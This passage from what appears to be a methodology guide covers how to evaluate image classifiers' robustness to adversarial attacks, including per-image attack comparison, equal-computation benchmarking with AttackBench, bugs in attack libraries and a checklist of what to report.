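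The tester should compare attacks image by image as well as by their totals. In the invented example, the other three attacks broke 70 of the 450 images that PGD missed, or about one in six. The totals look normal because PGD still broke the most images. A few such misses are expected, but 70 suggest that PGD needs more steps, more restarts or a different loss. After fixing PGD, the tester keeps the old successes and adds the new ones, so the score would stay at 38% or fall.

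The fix for accuracy that rises with ε makes the curve consistent but does not strengthen the attack, so the tester also has to run a multi-step attack.

It is hard to know how much weight to give a failed test at unlimited ε. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD with no limit on ε against six published defences, using ten images for each. It failed on two to five images for five of the defences and on all ten for the sixth. They conclude that the evaluations of all six are unreliable. The failures show that APGD was getting stuck, but not how much lower the accuracy at 8/255 would be if it weren't. A tester who sees such failures should try to fix the attack.

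Passing every check in the table does not prove robustness either. Carlini and colleagues expect some useless defences to pass their whole checklist, and note that some of the strongest defences do not meet every item on it.

### Comparing attacks with equal computation

Two testers can run an attack with the same name and get very different results. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under equal conditions on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each attack was allowed at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Limiting passes is fairer than limiting steps because one attack may need one backward pass per step while another needs two, and restarts multiply the total. The AttackBench software wraps the network, counts every pass, stops the attack at the limit and keeps the best image found.

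The benchmark then measures how close each attack came to the best result that any of them achieved. For every image, the researchers take the smallest perturbation that worked in any attack. From these they draw a curve of accuracy against ε, which is the lowest that all the attacks together can produce. An attack's score on one network is

$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - S}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - S^*},$$

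where ρ is the clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest ε at which the combined attacks reduce accuracy to zero, and $S$ and $S^*$ are the areas under the attack's own curve and the combined curve up to that point. An attack that matches the combined curve scores 100%, and one that finds nothing scores 0%.

FGSM averaged 62.9% on the CIFAR-10 networks under the L∞ norm, compared with 97.6% for targeted APGD. FGSM used about 20 backward passes per image, while targeted APGD used 584. FGSM needed more than one pass because the benchmark repeats it at different values of ε to find the smallest that works.

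Cinà and colleagues also found large differences between implementations of the same attack. On ImageNet under the L∞ norm, APGD scored 97.0% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in its original code. The two implementations use different losses by default, which may explain the gap. On CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm, which limits the total change to an image, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the ART library. ART starts the attack from five random points instead of one, so it used up its allowed passes before it could try smaller perturbations. The low score doesn't reflect a fault in the algorithm, and five restarts can help when the tester allows enough computation.

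The study reports five programming errors in attack code. It describes three that stop a run, in the original code of one attack and in the Torchattacks and Foolbox libraries. For example, the DeepFool attack in Torchattacks can look up a class number that does not exist. A crash alerts the tester, but an unsuitable default setting is harder to notice because it produces a believable score. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary of the project by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, advises testers to audit attack code before relying on it.

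Equal budgets matter when comparing how well attacks use computation. With 2,000 passes, a tester can run PGD for 1,000 steps, PGD for 100 steps from each of ten starting points, or R+FGSM from 1,000 random points. When measuring the robustness of one classifier, a tester has no reason to limit a strong attack to the computation a weak one uses, because a success counts however long it took. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

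Allowing the same number of gradients against each of two defences can make the comparison unfair. If a randomised defence needs ten gradients for one reliable step, 1,000 gradients give 100 steps against it and 1,000 against an ordinary network. The randomised defence could then look stronger only because the attack on it had not finished. The tester should run both attacks until more steps stop helping, and report how many gradients each one used.

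### What to report

Another tester should be able to repeat the test without guessing at any setting:

| Item | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's goal and knowledge, the norm, and ε with its pixel scale |
| Model | The exact weights tested, the preprocessing, the full code and the rule for choosing the checkpoint |
| Images | The dataset, the number of images, how the tester chose them and the clean accuracy |
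| Attacks | The loss, steps, step size, restarts, target classes, random seeds and source networks for transfer |
| Software | The library and version for each attack, with any changes to the code or default settings |
| Computation | Forward and backward passes per image for each attack |
| Results | The combined score with its interval, the number of images each attack broke, and accuracy at several values of ε |
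| Problems | Any warning signs, what the tester did about them, and adaptive attacks that failed |

Carlini and colleagues ask developers to publish the trained model and a one-line command that classifies an image with the complete defence. Without these, checking a result can be very slow. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as attacking them. If a defence can refuse to classify an image, the report also needs to show how clean accuracy changes with the refusal threshold.

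A short table of varied attacks, each adapted to the defence, is more useful than a long table of near-duplicates such as the basic iterative method and PGD, which differ mainly in where they start. Comparisons with earlier defences should use the lowest accuracy anyone has found for them. If a paper reported 99% and a later attack reduced that to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

The report should include failed attempts so that the next tester doesn't repeat them. In their study of thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues described their steps in the order they took them, rather than building the account around the attack that finally worked.

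The tester should also publish the altered images and a file that lists which attacks broke which images. Later testers can then add an attack without running the old ones again, as AttackBench does with its rankings. In the invented example, a new attack that broke 30 of the 380 surviving images would lower the score from 38% to 35%.
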